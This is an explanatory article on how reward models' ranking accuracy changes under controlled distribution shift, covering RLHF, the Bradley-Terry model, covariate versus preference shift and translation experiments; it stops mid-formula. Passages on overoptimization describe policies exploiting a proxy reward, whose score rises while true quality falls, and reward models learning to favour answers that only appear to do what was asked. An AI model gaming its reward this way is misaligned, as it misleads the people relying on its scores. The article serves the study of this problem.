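# How reward model accuracy changes under controlled distribution shift

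## Reward models and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has marked the better one. They then use it to score millions of responses that people don't have time to read. Most of these responses were not in the training comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy on them may be quite different.

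### From comparisons to a trained policy

The reward model is part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This version is still the standard example of RLHF.

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors. The fine-tuned model then produced several responses to each of a larger set of prompts, and the labellers ranked four to nine of these at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the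 method to language models, people instead picked the best of four responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers two summaries of a Reddit post and asked for the better one.

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the fine-tuned language model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the network to output a single number instead.

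In the last stage, a language model called the policy is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage uses no human labels. These early pipelines used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves the policy in small steps by keeping each new version close to the previous one.

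A separate penalty ties the policy to its starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that the policy maximizes is

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would seldom write. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those in the reward model's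 training data. So the standard recipe already contains a guard against distribution shift, though a crude one, since it measures distance from the starting model and not whether the scores are still right.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons say which response is better, but the reward model has to produce a score for each response alone. The bridge is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

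P(A is preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response) )

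Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", and response B is "That depends on many factors". A reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 69%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 1.17, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

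Adding 5 to both scores gives A 6.2 and B 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in this way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the level of the scores, so developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. If a reward model's scores all fall by the same amount on an unfamiliar prompt, it still ranks the responses in the same order, so a lower average score in a new domain is not evidence of lower accuracy.

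The same cancellation makes DPO (direct preference optimization) possible. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution to the penalized objective, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) would take a great deal of computation to find, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. The Bradley-Terry loss can therefore train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained language model still contains a score, the first term on the right of the equation, and researchers call a model used this way an implicit reward model.

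A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy's weights. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers like it because studying it takes little compute and a formula gives its KL divergence from the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### Ranking accuracy

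The usual test of a reward model takes preference pairs that it did not see in training and counts how often the better response gets the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, wrote the measure with a rule for ties:

accuracy = (pairs in which the better response scores higher + ½ · pairs with equal scores) / all pairs

A reward model gets a pair right when it gives the higher score to the response the label favours, even if the scores are 0.41 and 0.40. Random scores give 50% accuracy. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, it is easy to compare across reward models with different scales, but it leaves out the size of the gap, which policy training uses.

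People disagree about which response is better, so 100% accuracy is rarely the right target for a reward model. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. The change of labellers lowered accuracy from 72.4%, for those whose judgments were in the training data, to 69.6% for the others.

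A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other, because the model can learn the majority view, while either labeller in a disagreeing pair may have departed from it. If every labeller departed from the majority independently and equally often, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each sided with it about 84% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would reach 84% accuracy. In practice, some prompts split people evenly, so 84% is only a rough guide to how much a model could still improve.

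This kind of noise makes it hard to compare accuracy across test sets. If a reward model scores 72% on one and 66% on another, it may be worse on the second, or the second may contain more pairs that are close in quality. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on Reddit summaries and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers only 66.5% of the time, but that was almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

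In the same work, each doubling of the training data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Labelling eight times as much data therefore raised accuracy by a little over three points, and a distribution shift that lowers accuracy by five points more than cancels that gain. These figures come from summarization models of 2020 and the exact slopes will not carry over, but they suggest why a fall of a few points deserves attention.

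### A gold reward model in place of people

Testing a reward model under shift requires fresh labels for each new batch of responses. Human labels are expensive, and a new group of labellers may judge by a different standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided both problems by using a reward model in place of human labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treated its scores as ground truth, and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

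As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and later fell. For best-of-N the curve followed

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). The researchers guessed the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and not just a curve drawn through known points. They expected the downward term to come mostly from the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy moves on to lengths where the rule no longer holds. This is an interpretation, though a plausible one. The gold curve by itself doesn't show how many pairs the proxy ranks wrongly at each stage.

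This set-up suits controlled experiments because the gold model applies the same rule to every response, however odd. A fall in the proxy's accuracy therefore has to come from covariate shift (changed inputs under the same rule), not preference shift (a changed rule). Labels also cost almost nothing, and a researcher can get more at any point in training.

A gold reward model can't capture the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. A labeller may choose an answer that only appears to do what the user asked, and a gold reward model trained on such labels learns to reward the mistake. They also warned that reward models correlate with one another. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and a proxy may imitate a similar model more easily than a person. If so, experiments with a gold model understate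 the errors that a reward model makes about human judgment.

Perfectly consistent labels are also unrealistic. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a more recent version of the set-up, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. In some runs they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold score, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Scored against those labels, the gold model would have an accuracy of 66.4%, although it is always right by construction. A test with noisy labels can therefore greatly understate a reward model's accuracy. More data helped slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score that a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square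 root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers got these results by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed model, and left human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

### Responses that the reward model has never scored

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) argues that a reward model should be accurate "off-policy, on states the agent has never visited", even though machine learning models tend to give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data. Without correct scores for behaviour it hasn't tried, the agent has no reason to try good behaviour or avoid bad behaviour. For a language model, the unvisited states are responses that the policy does not yet produce.

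Leike and colleagues used Atari games to illustrate the danger of training against a frozen reward model. Researchers had trained a reward model on human feedback, frozen it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training continued, the reward model's score rose while the real game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues suggested collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model also learns from the agent's current behavior. Early language-model pipelines did some of this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes a variant that periodically retrains the reward model on new samples. A few of the InstructGPT comparisons came from policies already trained with PPO, but most came from the supervised models.

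Most published accuracy figures for reward models come from off-policy benchmarks, which are fixed test sets whose responses came from other models. On-policy samples are responses drawn from the policy as it stands at a given moment of training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to on-policy samples, so accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when its prompts and responses differ substantially from these. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that the policy can improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Accuracy doesn't capture this problem because it ignores the size of the gap between scores.

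One question is which shifts reduce accuracy most: new prompts, new wording, another language or domain, responses from an unfamiliar model, or changes in the policy during training. The other is whether a reward model's score on a fixed benchmark carries over to a policy later trained against it.

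## Changed inputs, changed preferences, and how tests separate them

Every labelled preference pair comes about in three steps. A prompt x arrives, a generator (the language model that writes the responses) produces responses A and B, and a judge picks one. The probability of ending up with a particular pair in which A wins is the product of the steps:

p(x) · π(A | x) · π(B | x) · P(A preferred to B | x, A, B)

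*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) factors the data this way to study what happens as a policy trains. The prompts and judges stay the same, and only π, the probabilities of the responses, changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the prompts or the responses that doesn't change the probability that one given response to a given prompt is preferred over another. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) divides it into prompt shift, where the prompts come from a new distribution, and response shift, where only the responses do. Preference shift is a change in that probability for the same prompt and the same two responses.

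The last factor is a probability because judges disagree. If 70% of labellers prefer A in both data sets, many individual labels will differ between the two, but the preferences haven't shifted. The prompt is also part of the input, so adding "answer in one sentence" to a request is covariate shift, even though it can turn the worse response into the better one, because the rule for judging responses already covered such instructions.

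Preference shift in the formal sense doesn't always mean that anyone's taste has changed. It can happen because the prompt leaves out a relevant fact. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the date, so if the prompt doesn't include the date, the probability that response A wins changes when the prime minister does. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists unrecorded factors among the causes of a changed relation between inputs and labels, along with changes in measurement error and user behaviour.

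### When changed inputs do lasting harm

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the lasting damage from a change in input distribution depends on whether the model can represent the true rule. A model is called well specified if it can and misspecified if it can't. The usual training method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. If the model is well specified and the sample is large enough, no reweighting of the training examples improves on maximum likelihood, even if the model will later face a different mix of inputs. If the model is misspecified, the best choice in large samples is to weight each example by its input's frequency in the target distribution divided by its frequency in the source. At moderate sample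 sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and these ratios.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the well-specified case. At any single input, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, because any other prediction adds a KL divergence, which is never negative. A well-specified model has a parameter setting that predicts the true probability at every input, so this setting also has the lowest average loss whatever the mix of inputs. A misspecified model has no such setting, so its best fit has larger errors on rare inputs in order to reduce errors on common ones, and it is no longer the best fit when the rare inputs become common.

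Suppose that the quality of a response rises with its length up to 300 words and falls after that, and that a reward model can only multiply the length by a constant. If all the training pairs contain responses shorter than 300 words, training makes the constant positive, and the reward model ranks every such pair correctly. But it ranks every pair of responses longer than 300 words wrongly. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% although the labellers' preferences haven't changed, and training on more pairs of short responses wouldn't help. Training only on long responses would make the constant negative, so the model would rank long pairs correctly and short pairs wrongly.

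Now give the reward model a second constant for the words beyond 300. It can represent the true rule, but if no training response is longer than 300 words, the data say nothing about the second constant. "Enough data" therefore has to mean enough data of the right kind. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much. They proved that the extra loss on the target, compared with the best possible fit, shrinks roughly in proportion to

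Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of training examples, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. These measure how precisely an average example from each distribution pins down the parameters. The trace is large when the target depends on parameters about which the source is uninformative. If 1% of the training pairs are on the long side of 300 words and all the target pairs are, the trace is 100, against 1 for training on long pairs only, so the same precision takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

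Researchers disagree about whether real reward models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified. Ackermann and colleagues instead assume that the true human reward generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. If so, a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited labels. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this with Shimodaira's weights.

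Neither side has measurements on this point. A network with billions of parameters can certainly learn a bend at 300 words, so the rigid model in the example is oversimplified. But the other problem is severe for a flexible network, because many functions fit the training pairs equally well and disagree elsewhere. The main theorem of Ge and colleagues also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of a large neural network. The theory for the misspecified case is even less developed, and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the understanding of how the two problems interact "fairly immature".

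Researchers can tell the two explanations apart in a given case by repeatedly adding source data and measuring accuracy on the target. If accuracy keeps rising towards that of a reward model trained on the target, the problem was a shortage of informative data. If it levels off well below that, misspecification is the better explanation, unless the source contains no data of the relevant kind.

### How a fitted reward can depend on the other responses

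*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of misspecification that a bigger network can't fix. The argument assumes that the reward model can give any score to any response and learns from unlimited comparisons. The only restriction is the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows each response one score.

The best-fitting scores provably reproduce each response's average win rate against responses drawn from the training distribution. Predictions for particular pairs of responses can be wrong as long as the errors cancel in this average. If the mix of responses they are compared against changes, the errors no longer cancel, and the scores have to change too.

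Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people each have consistent preferences but the group's preferences are circular. The first person ranks three responses C, A, B from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The example also shows how a fitted reward changes with its training data. The table gives each response's average win rate for two training mixes, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The win rates determine the order of the scores.

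| Mix of training responses | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 20% B, 60% C | 43.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% | B, C, A |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | C, A, B |

When most of the training responses are C, the reward model scores response B above response A because B usually beats C and A usually loses to C. Yet two thirds of the people prefer A to B. When most of the training responses are A, the same procedure ranks A above B. The people, the responses and the amount of data are the same in both rows.

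The theorem applies only when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they do fit, every training distribution that includes all the responses gives the same score gaps. Preferences can fail to fit without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and likewise B to C and A to C, perhaps because one label in ten is a slip. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so two preferences at 9 to 1 imply that people prefer A to C at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time, rather than 90%. Any mix of the three responses still gives the order A, B, C, and only the score gaps change. Ranking accuracy would therefore stay the same, but the change in gaps would affect a policy trained on the scores.

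The theorem shows only that, even in ideal conditions, some other distribution over the same responses changes the fitted gap. It doesn't show how large the change is, and Munos and colleagues don't measure how far real labellers depart from Bradley-Terry, so the size of the effect in practice remains open. They propose a preference model that takes both responses together and predicts the winner. In the ideal case, its predictions don't depend on how often each response occurred in training, but Munos and colleagues accept that this dependence may remain when data is limited or the model is imperfect.

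### Five ways to hold the standard of judgment fixed

If two data sets have no prompts in common, their labels can't contradict each other, so the data alone can't show whether the labeling rule changed between them. For this reason, Cai and colleagues compare the two rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. An experimenter who wants to study new inputs has to rely on how the labels were produced. There are five usual ways to do this.

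The easiest way to create a controlled shift is to change the text of existing pairs and keep the old labels. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took English summaries with human labels and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. In a second experiment, they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could raise gradually. This method gives tight control because each changed pair can be compared with its original. However, the change can alter which response is better, for example when a bad translation ruins the good summary but not the bad one. LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the labels still hold after heavy random editing. When a prompt is unintelligible, there is hardly a right answer about which summary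 fits it.

Even a few reversed labels can lower a reward model's measured accuracy when the model is no worse. Suppose a model matches the true preference in 72% of pairs both before and after a rewrite, and the rewrite reverses the true preference in 5% of pairs, independently of the model's errors. Measured against the original labels, accuracy becomes 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05, or 69.8%. The 2.2-point drop comes entirely from wrong labels. Relabelling a few hundred rewritten pairs would reveal the problem.

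A second method keeps the same labellers and changes the prompts. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labellers had judged. This rules out a change of labellers, but people judge some texts less reliably than others. A labeller who can easily tell whether a summary captures a complaint about a flatmate may lose patience with a long news article and choose the summary that reads better. Accuracy then falls partly because the labels are noisier. The labellers' instructions and training must also stay the same, or they may apply a different rule.

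With an AI judge, a researcher can label new responses to old prompts in bulk. For their response-shift test, Lin and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference data set labeled by GPT-4, and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had further preference training. GPT-4 then compared the new responses under the data set's original protocol. The procedure stays the same, but the judge is also a language model and may be less reliable on the new responses. If it favors a style that only the new generator uses, it will count a reward model's correct choices as errors. Providers also update models, sometimes without changing the name, so the new labels may come from a different version of the judge. Researchers can check for these problems by having people label a sample of both the old and the new responses and comparing how often the judge agrees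 with them on each.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The label then doesn't depend on who is judging, and the standard can stay the same across generators, languages and years. But this narrow standard gives the same score to two correct answers even when one is much clearer, and it counts a lucky guess after bad reasoning as a success. A reward model trained on general human preferences may lose accuracy on such a test because people care about things that the checker ignores. In that case, the labels have introduced a preference shift, which can be avoided by training and testing against the same checker.

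The fifth way is to label responses with a gold reward model, which may share mistakes with the smaller model. A gold model also gives each response a single score, as Bradley-Terry does, so its labels can never form a cycle like the one among the three people above. If human preferences do contain such cycles, experiments with a gold model leave out one of the ways in which changed responses can harm a reward model. The gold model also keeps labeling responses so strange that its scores no longer mean much. The rule stays constant for those responses, but a reward model that departs from it may not be making a mistake that a person would care about.

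### Splitting a fall in accuracy into two parts

Often both the inputs and the judges have changed, and the question is how much each contributed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard split for the average loss. Written for accuracy, it is

total change = (new inputs, old rule − old inputs, old rule) + (new inputs, new rule − new inputs, old rule)

where each entry stands for the accuracy under that combination. The idea is much older than machine learning. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such splits to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which divides a disparity into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs.

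Accuracy on new inputs under the old rule is usually hard to measure. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts employment from demographic data. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Nobody can find out whether a particular Marylander would have had a job in West Virginia, so the researchers have to estimate accuracy under the West Virginia rule from people whose demographics are common in both states. The accuracy is easier to measure with preference data, because the experimenter can give the new pairs to the old annotators.

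Suppose a reward model is 78% accurate on its source data and 62% accurate on target data with different prompts and different annotators. The source annotators then relabel the target pairs, and the reward model agrees with their labels on 70% of the pairs. The changed inputs account for the 8-point drop from 78% to 70%, and the changed preferences account for the 8-point drop from 70% to 62%.

There is a way to check these figures. Say that the source and target annotators agree on 80% of the target pairs. The reward model matches a target label in two cases: when it matches the source label and the two groups agree, or when it departs from the source label and the two groups disagree (with only two options, both departures lead to the same response). If the reward model's errors are independent of the disagreements between the groups, the expected accuracy is

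0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

which is what the experiment found. The split itself doesn't need the independence assumption, since all three accuracies are measured. A researcher who skipped the relabelling would need it, in order to work back from 62% and an agreement rate of 80% to the missing 70%.

This shortcut is risky because the reward model's accuracy against the target annotators depends on which pairs the two groups disagree about. If all the disagreements fell on pairs that the model gets wrong by the source labels, its accuracy would be 90%. If they all fell on pairs that it gets right, its accuracy would be 50%. The formula also fails when the disagreement is only noise. A second set of annotators from the source group might agree with the first set just 80% of the time because the pairs are hard. The reward model should match both sets equally often, at 70%, but the formula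 still gives 62%. The error arises because the formula uses the first set of labels as the truth, which makes ordinary disagreement look like a preference shift. An agreement rate between two groups is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the annotators within each group agree with each other.

The split also depends on which change comes first. The experimenter could instead have asked the target annotators to label the source pairs. If they agreed with the source annotators on 90% of those pairs, and their disagreements were independent of the reward model's errors, the model's accuracy would be 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1, or 72.4%. Changing the preferences first would then lower accuracy by 5.6 points, and changing the inputs afterwards would lower it by another 10.4. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the two groups disagree more about the target pairs than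 about the source pairs. With enough annotators, it is worth measuring all four combinations of pairs and annotator groups.

### Pairs that are closer in quality

Accuracy can fall after a change of inputs because the new pairs are closer in quality, even if the reward model has not become worse at judging. Suppose the difference between a reward model's two scores equals the true difference in quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The model then ranks a pair correctly unless the error reverses the sign of the difference. Its accuracy is 97.7% when the true difference is 2 and 69.1% when it is 0.5, although the distribution of errors is the same.

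If 80% of the source pairs have the large gap and 20% the small one, the accuracy is 92%. With the proportions reversed in the target, it falls 17 points to 75%, even though the reward model is no worse at judging either kind of pair. Such changes are easy to produce by accident. One response from a strong model and one from a weak model will usually differ more than two responses from the same strong model, so switching from mixed generators to a single one can lower accuracy. Formally this is still covariate shift, and the decomposition of Cai and colleagues has a separate term for the loss caused by a larger share of hard examples that were already present in training.

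Such a fall in accuracy is still harmful, even though it isn't evidence that the unfamiliar inputs made the reward model's scores worse. Each error on a close pair loses little quality, but errors are much more common on close pairs. In the example, choosing the higher-scoring response loses an average of 0.15 units of quality per pair when the gap is 0.5, and only 0.05 when the gap is 2.

The most direct remedy is to group the pairs by the size of their quality gap and compare accuracy on source and target within each group. In the example, this would show no fall in accuracy. The researcher needs an independent measure of quality, such as gold scores or the share of a large panel that preferred the winner. A single person's rating is a poor measure because pairs selected for a large rated gap include many whose true gap is smaller, and this can happen more often in one data set than in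 the other.

Alternatively, one can train a reference model on the target, with the same architecture and number of comparisons as the original reward model, and test both on the same held-out target pairs. The gap between them approximates what Ge and colleagues call excess risk, which is the loss on the target minus the lowest loss the model could have reached there. In the earlier example, the reward model scored 70% on target pairs labelled by the source annotators. If a reference model trained on other target pairs labelled by those annotators scores 74%, then 4 of the 8 points attributed to the inputs come from harder pairs or noisier labels, and the other 4 from having trained on the wrong distribution. The labels have to come from the source annotators, because a reference model trained on the target annotators' labels would also learn their preferences, and its advantage would mix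 the two kinds of shift again. The drawback is that this method needs many target labels, and anyone who had that many would normally just train on them.

Annotator agreement is easier to collect and gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on news summaries nearly matched the labellers' agreement with each other, so the difficulty of the task clearly explains some of its low accuracy. But by the same rough calculation as for the InstructGPT labellers, always predicting the majority choice would have been about 79% accurate on those summaries. The reward model may therefore still have had much room to improve, and matching the agreement rate doesn't prove that a shift did no harm.

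### How large a fall has to be

Many of the drops in accuracy in this field are only a few points, so sampling error matters. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy around 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The difference between two such accuracies from separate test sets has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance.

Tests that change the text of existing pairs can do much better, because each pair serves as its own control. Suppose accuracy falls from 72% to 70% on 1,000 pairs after a rewrite. What matters is how many pairs changed sides. If 50 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

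√( (50 + 30) − (50 − 30)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 points

and the fall is a little over two standard errors. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given 2 points and no clear result. The same calculation applies to two reward models tested on the same pairs, and there too a researcher needs the pair-by-pair results and not just the two averages.

Pairs with the same prompt aren't independent. Ranking nine responses, for example, produces 36 pairs that reuse those nine texts, so counting the pairs as separate observations makes the standard error too small. It's safer to estimate it by resampling whole prompts.

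Published error ranges often don't show how much the accuracy would change with a different sample of test pairs. Lin and colleagues report the standard deviation over three random seeds, which shows how much the result depends on the training run. LeVine and colleagues report it across the three languages in the translation test and across ten sets of random edits in the other test. These ranges can be small even when the test set is too small to establish that accuracy fell.

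## Changing the prompts or changing the responses

A preference pair contains a prompt and two responses. If an experimenter changes all three at once and accuracy falls, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI seem to have been the first to change the prompts and the responses separately and then together in one experiment.

### Translated summaries

The reward model in the experiment was OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), built on DeBERTa, a network that encodes text but can't write responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives its size as about 435 million parameters, which is small compared with the 7 or 8 billion now common in reward models. LeVine and colleagues tested it on English summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, one of the four data sets it was trained on. OpenAssistant reports 71.5% accuracy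 on validation pairs from that data set. LeVine and colleagues measured 72.3%, which is close enough to suggest that their starting accuracy doesn't come from memorized pairs.

The table gives the results of their translation test, averaged over French, Spanish and German. The last column, calibration error, measures how much the model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
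|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Doing both lowered it by 7.9, a little less than the sum. The three drops rank in the same order in each language. Accuracy with translated responses ranged from 65.2% for German to 66.4% for Spanish, and with translated prompts it stayed within 0.2 points of 70.3%. But all three languages use the same underlying pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be.

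Translating the prompts into French as well as the responses lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points on average. The language mismatch therefore can't be the main reason for the low accuracy on English prompts with French responses, since removing it should have helped.

Translation gives only one strength of shift, whereas random word edits can damage the texts to different degrees. When each word has a 25% chance of being edited, one prompt contains the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". At 75%, hardly any of the prompt's meaning is left.

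Accuracy fell as the text became more corrupted, and it fell more when the corruption was in the responses than in the prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers had expected. A random prompt contains no information about which summary is better, so the remaining accuracy must come from the responses alone.

The translation results resembled those for random edits at a probability of about 15%. LeVine and colleagues suspect that translation is a mild shift because the underlying network was pretrained on many languages and represents a French sentence much like its English equivalent. They left this question for future work. OpenAssistant lists English as the model's only language.

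### Calibration

A reward model's confidence in its choice is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response with the higher score, σ(|r(x, A) − r(x, B)|). It runs from 50%, when the scores are equal, towards 100%. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten equal ranges of confidence, called bins, and computed

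ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | average confidence in bin m − accuracy in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 600 pairs have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, and another 400 have 60% and 58%. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2, or 9.8 points.

In the word-editing test, calibration was worst for mildly damaged responses and excellent for badly damaged ones, even better than for the original text. With mild damage, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model often scored the wrong response much higher. With heavy damage, confidence also dropped far enough to match accuracy. This is probably because mildly damaged text still contains many of the patterns that produced large score gaps in training, while two strings of random words contain little the model can use to tell them apart.

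Good calibration on gibberish isn't very useful, because a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence also has an ECE of zero. The mild cases are more worrying. A policy trains on the gaps between scores, so a large gap that favours the worse response pushes the policy harder towards it.

If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence can be roughly estimated from the table by adding its ECE to its accuracy. This gives about 87% on the original pairs, 86% with translated responses and 81% with translated prompts. So translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but hardly changed confidence, while translating the prompts lowered confidence by more than accuracy. Translating the prompts also changed ECE from 14.5% to 10.8%, which isn't negligible beside the rise to 20.0% for translated responses, although LeVine and colleagues describe calibration as largely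 unaffected by new prompts. This pattern in confidence may not hold beyond translation, since in the word-editing test confidence fell more when the responses were damaged than when the prompts were.

### Detecting a shift from the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs without access to the training data or the inside of the reward model. They used the energy score, which they adapted from image and text classification:

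energy = −log( e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B) )

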